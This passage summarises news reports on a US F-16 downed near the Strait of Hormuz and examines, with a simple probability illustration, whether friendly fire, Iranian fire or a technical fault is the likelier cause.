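By 6 December several news organisations, including i24NEWS in *US military examines possible friendly fire in F-16 crash off Oman* (2026), were reporting that the military was looking into possible friendly fire. According to Sega's *Американският F-16 е свален от "приятелски огън*, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that another American fighter had probably hit the F-16. Hindustan Times' *US probing downed F-16 near Strait of Hormuz as potential friendly fire* summarises what three unnamed officials told CNN. Intelligence officials had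 seen no flashes on the ground that would suggest Iranian fire, and intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking one another who had shot the plane down. The officials had not ruled out Iranian fire, however, and President Trump said the jet might have been hit or might have had a technical problem.

Iran's armed forces said that another American F-16 had shot the fighter down by mistake. The Iranian news agency Mehr had earlier credited Iran's air defences, then withdrew the report. Iran's denial is somewhat credible because a military at war would normally want credit for shooting down an enemy fighter, but Iran also gains from embarrassing the United States.

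Most of this evidence counts against Iranian fire without favouring friendly fire over a technical fault. Suppose that the three explanations started out equally likely and that American sensors would have noticed 90% of Iranian launches. The missing flash then reduces the chance of Iranian fire from 33% to 5% and raises the chances of friendly fire and a technical fault to 48% each. But if the sensors were not working or not watching that area, the missing flash is weak evidence, just as a missing IFF reply is when the set is broken. Investigators can look for missile damage in the wreckage and check whether any American fighter in the area returned with a missile missing.
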